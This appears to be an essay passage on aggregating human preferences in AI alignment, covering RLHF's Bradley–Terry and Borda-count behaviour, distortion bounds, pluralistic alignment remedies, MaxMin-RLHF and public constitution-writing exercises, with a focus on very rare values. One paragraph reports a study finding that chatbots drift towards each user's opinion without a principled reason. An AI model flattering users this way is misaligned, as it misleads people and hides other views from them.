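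Designers could restrict what the AI may do instead of filtering what people want. *Position* proposes a fixed minimum standard, under which an AI should help people competently but must stay accurate, honest and lawful. The paper argues that an AI that followed local opinion would often have to support practices that its makers publicly reject. In one survey it cites, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe was never justifiable. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment.

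Above the floor, the AI would adapt to its users by following local conventions, such as language, manners and diet, and by respecting people's choices on questions with no objectively correct answer, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation. This accommodates a wide range of harmless values, including most religious practice and most utilitarian plans.

Some well-meant wishes would still fall below the floor. The AI would have to refuse a family that wanted it to tell a dying grandmother she will recover, or a religious school that wanted it to teach a creation story as scientific fact. *Position* would forbid kind lies even if extrapolated humanity endorsed them, which is one of its main differences from CEV.

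The floor was not designed to stop a cruel majority. *Position* defines lawfulness as helping to keep rules predictable and applying them equally to everyone, and it acknowledges that this doesn't make every law just. If 90% of people voted to legalise owning artificial people and enforced the law consistently, an AI could help them while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. *Position* would keep separate safety rules against lawful but harmful acts. Those rules might still stop the AI, but somebody would have to decide whether harm to artificial people counts.

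## What AI systems trained on many people's preferences show

Nobody has run CEV, but AI developers already combine the preferences of thousands of people when they train chatbots. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two replies to the same question and choose the better one. Developers pool these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives higher scores to the kinds of replies raters tended to prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. The reward model usually has no information about who made which choice.

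Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about a distant galaxy. Reply A recommends leaving it alone, and reply B recommends filling it with happy people. Ninety-nine raters choose A and one chooses B. The standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, sets the chance that a rater prefers A at e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. To match the 99%, *a* must exceed *b* by ln 99, or about 4.6. A chatbot trained only to maximise its score will then give reply A every time. The lone rater's choice made A's lead smaller than it would have been, but it didn't change a single reply. (In practice, developers also keep the chatbot close to its original version, so it may still give B occasionally for that reason.)

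A minority can lose even when it cares far more than the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 80% of customers lose 1 point each when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 50. Customers gain 9.2 points on average from the mention, but they prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

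Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when raters disagree, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule. If raters compare all pairs equally often, a reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. This can produce a different winner from majority rule. Suppose 51 people rank three replies A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so it averages 51%. B gets 49% against A and 100% against C, which averages 74.5%, so B wins.

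B wins because the comparison includes C, a reply that nobody prefers to B. Developers can therefore help or harm a minority by choosing which replies to compare. But this is little help to a very small group. If the split were 99 to 1, B would need 99 replies like C to win, and if only one person in a million favoured B, it would need about a million.

### What comparisons leave out

The reward model treats disagreement among raters as one person's inconsistency. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. To measure how much worse off this could leave real users, they divide the average utility users could have had if the developers had known everyone's utilities by the average they get. They call this ratio the distortion, so a distortion of 2 means that users get half the average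 utility they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable because one choice reveals little about how strongly a person feels. Suppose 2.5% of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. In the model Gölz and colleagues use, people choose their preferred option more reliably when they care more. With a typical setting of the model's reliability parameter (β = 5), someone in the minority picks A 99.3% of the time, and someone in the majority picks the alternative only 51.2% of the time. A therefore wins about half its comparisons, and the data look the same as if everyone were indifferent, although A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of the other options.

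For a group of one in a million to produce the same tie, everyone else would have to value their preferred options at only 0.0000004. If they cared any more, the comparisons would favour the majority. Harsanyi's theorem led to a similar result, in which a tiny weight mattered only when everyone else was almost indifferent.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 at this setting if each person makes only one comparison. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves that guarantee. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head votes. RLHF has a worse guarantee, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β if the chatbot must stay close to its original version. These theorems concern the worst possible populations and use no data from real people.

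Nash learning's advantage also concerns the average user. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if 50.1% of people prefer one of two replies and 49.9% prefer the other, both RLHF and Nash learning give the first reply every time. If a few people change their minds, the chatbot gives the second reply every time instead.

### The same scores can produce a winner or a lottery

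A chatbot could draw its replies at random, using the probabilities that the reward model has fitted, instead of always giving the reply with the highest score. In the galaxy example, it would then recommend leaving the galaxy alone in 99% of its replies and filling it with happy people in the other 1%.

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a system of this kind affects people's welfare, on average, as if it drew one rater at random for each question and followed that rater's choice. If the same pool of raters covers every question and they choose reliably, this is random dictatorship. The proof assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of a reply's features and that users ask the same mix of questions that raters saw. Under those assumptions, a view held by one person in a million would shape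 about a thousand of every billion replies, though most of those replies would go to people who don't share it.

The same comparisons and scores can give a 1% minority nothing or its proportional share, depending on how the chatbot uses the scores. Majority voting and a random dictatorship over the galaxies differ in the same way.

Kim and colleagues would prefer to give each group's favourite reply a probability close to the group's share of the population. But pooled comparisons don't always reveal those shares. In one population, half the people might rank three replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another, half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, so the data are identical, even though A is the favourite of half the first population and of nobody in the second. Their method works out which population shares would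 fit the data and guarantees each group at least some fraction of its share. To do better, developers would have to record who made which choices.

### Raters who end up worse off

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several rules on real choices, including those in Community Alignment, a dataset in which more than 3,000 people in five countries compared chatbot replies. For the 2,387 people who had answered at least 20 questions, they estimated how much each person cared about 15 features of a reply. They calculated how well each person would do under each rule, compared with a model that chose between two replies at random.

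RLHF, a random dictatorship, and even the rule that maximised total welfare each left some people worse off than the coin flip did. The researchers then set a floor on how badly the model could serve anyone. This protected everybody in the dataset, but average welfare fell, and it fell further as they raised the floor. Most of the loss came from protecting a few people with unusual preferences. The floor protects them by giving them extra weight, so the model fits everyone else's preferences less well.

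People lose more when they disagree about whether a feature is good or bad than when they disagree only about how much it matters. In two other datasets, on allocating donated kidneys and surplus food, people mostly agreed about which features were good. They disagreed about this in Community Alignment and in a large set of trolley problems, which ask whom a vehicle should hit when it can't avoid everyone. People attached to the Third Temple and people attached to the Al-Aqsa Mosque also disagree about what is good, so the kidney data would understate how much people could lose in that dispute.

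### Four remedies, and a value held by one person in a million

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works that try to preserve disagreement instead of averaging people's views. They distinguish three aims, using the example of whether a city should have more car-free streets. If 50% of people hold the view "expand broadly", 30% "expand with exemptions" and 20% "keep current access", a model could give each answer at those rates. It could also cover all three views in every answer, or let the user choose a perspective, such as that of someone who has difficulty walking. Other researchers aim to protect whichever group does worst.

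A model that matched the population perfectly would express a one-in-a-million view in one answer out of a million. Real methods are unlikely to be that exact. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small set of reward models so that the fraction of models preferring one reply to another matches the fraction of people who do. It measures error as the average squared difference between those fractions. Leaving out a group of one in a million changes each fraction by at most a millionth and the squared difference by at most a trillionth, so including the group does almost nothing to reduce the measured error.

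Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, and the remaining models will still match the population fairly well. They see this as an advantage, because the removed models might give high scores to things that most people would strongly reject. Removing them would exclude fanatics, but could also exclude harmless eccentrics. A total utilitarian's model might be kept, since she may agree with everyone else about recipes and homework, but it would then reflect her taste in chatbot replies and almost none of her views about galaxies.

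A model can also match a population's overall preferences while being very wrong about groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose option A, but the model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. If the groups are equally large, the model's overall figure of 50% is still correct.

**Covering every reasonable view** is the most generous approach to rare values, because an answer that lists three views can give each a paragraph whether it has four billion supporters or four thousand. However, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and an answer has no room for thousands of them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) measures coverage with a 60-question benchmark that groups people's written opinions into clusters and checks whether a reply represents them. A view that nobody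 in the data held has no cluster, so a model isn't penalized for omitting it. Describing a view in an answer also gives it no control over what anyone does.

A user with a very unusual outlook can ask a chatbot to reason from it without affecting what other users receive. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how much people can gain when they don't all have to receive the same thing. The study used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. Its method served different mixtures of coffees to six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age, gender and knowledge of coffee. Each group's score was the ratio of how well it would have done with its best fixed mixture to how well it actually did, so lower scores were better. The worst-served group's score averaged 1.08 with this method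 and 1.28 when Nash learning chose one mixture for everybody. Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, which was also better than Nash learning.

Their guarantee covers only groups named in advance, and it needs more data as the smallest group shrinks. A group of one in a million would need roughly 10,000 times as many comparisons as a group of 1%. Coffee is also an easy case, because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. People can't each have their own version of the Temple Mount, and a utilitarian who cares about every galaxy gains little from a chatbot that agrees with her.

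Chatbots may also adapt to users who never asked them to. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) warn that a model that agrees with each user will look diverse across the population, although no user meets a different view. In a small test with contested questions, two chatbots tended to move towards the user's opinion and scored poorly on whether they had a principled reason for doing so. A person with a rare value would hear such a chatbot praise it but would gain no influence on anyone else.

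**Protecting the worst-off group.** *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training a model to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible, however small that group is. If option A gave 10 points to everyone except one person in a million, who got 1, and option B gave everybody 2, the model should choose B. This rule gives a rare value far more weight than the other remedies do, provided the developers recognise its holders as a group and can compare their satisfaction with other people's. But a sect that was miserable whenever heretics went unpunished would have the same claim to protection. The floor that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose is more moderate, since it prevents losses beyond a set point and otherwise maximises total welfare.

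| Remedy | What a value held by one person in a million gets | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the population | One answer in a million at best | Very precise training |
| Covering every reasonable view | Possibly a full hearing, but no control | Somebody including it in the list |
| Letting users choose | Nearly everything in private matters, almost nothing in shared ones | A model that understands the value |
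| Protecting the worst-off group | Possibly a decisive say | Recognition as a group, and a common scale |
| A floor for each person | Protection from serious loss, but no fixed share | A record of each person's preferences |

### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public to help write the rules their models follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The votes revealed two groups with different outlooks, and the organisers kept statements that were popular in both. About half of the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and was about as capable.

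The organisers left out statements on which the groups disagreed. One of these, the statement closest to utilitarianism, would have put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. Like CEV, the exercise acted where people agreed, but the organisers didn't first try to work out what people would think after hearing each other's arguments at length.

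OpenAI published a similar exercise in August 2025, in which just over 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible replies to contested questions. The company compared their rankings with its own written rules for how models should behave, and the two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted changes to the rules and made the final decision on which to adopt. It rejected a proposal to let its models produce political material tailored to particular groups, because of the risk of large-scale manipulation.

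Later in 2025, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens if developers keep raters' disagreements in the training data. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, they recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to questions about gender. People who rated the same reply gave different scores in 85.3% of cases. The researchers trained some models on every individual rating and others on the majority's verdict for each reply. Training on every rating reduced toxic language by about 53% more than training on majority verdicts. It also supplied about three times as many data points, which may explain part of the improvement. The study didn't measure whether minorities gained more influence, and the reduction in toxic language doesn't show that they did.

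Like surveys, panels of this size almost always miss very rare values. A random panel of 1,000 has about a 99.9% chance of including nobody who holds a one-in-a-million value. If a company recruited a new panel every week for ten years, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of the panels included such a person. Even if one did, a rule that kept only widely popular statements would discard the value.

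Statistical guarantees don't solve this problem. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, compares training an AI to a jury trial, in which a sample decides for the population. Qiu proves that with a large enough sample, the decision will agree with people's preferences about as often across the whole population as it does in the sample. But ignoring one person in a million on every question would lower this rate of agreement by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Developers would need about 100 million times as many answers to reduce the guarantee's margin of error from one percentage point to 0.0001.

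Simulated people are cheaper to survey than real ones, but they seem to leave out even common disagreements. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that when a recent OpenAI model played a range of Americans, on three of five survey questions 97–100% of them gave the same answer, far less variation than in surveys of real people. An AI that used inaccurate simulations to work out what humanity wants could find a consensus that doesn't exist.

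### From raters' answers to extrapolated wishes

Whether it matters that a minority is missing from the raters depends on why developers consult them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons. Raters might extend the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers could handle, in which case they don't need to resemble the public. They might provide evidence about something the designers don't know. Or they might have authority of their own, like a small legislature, in which case it is unfair to leave people out. CEV gives people authority of this last kind, but developers collect much of their data without intending to give raters that authority.

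Many of the answers may not express values either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an opinion on the spot or understand the same question differently. When they removed the least consistent raters from two datasets, the majority's view of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. As with mistaken survey answers, errors like these can outnumber the votes for a rare value. If 1% of raters chose between two replies at random, they would cast about 5,000 times as many votes for the less popular reply as a group making up one in a million raters.

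The experiments therefore provide very little evidence about premise 2, that values survive extrapolation. No rater spent years reflecting, and hardly any of the questions concerned the far future. CEV would also avoid several faults that researchers have found in RLHF. It would count everyone instead of a sample, and it could examine how strongly people feel instead of guessing from a few choices.

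The evidence bears more directly on premise 3, that the procedure turns a value's holders into influence for that value. Even with perfect knowledge of all 100 people in the galaxy example, an AI would still need a rule for whether to recommend reply A every time or reply B 1% of the time. Better data also wouldn't settle how much average welfare to give up to protect the few people who, Wojtowicz and colleagues found, did worse than they would have with a coin toss.
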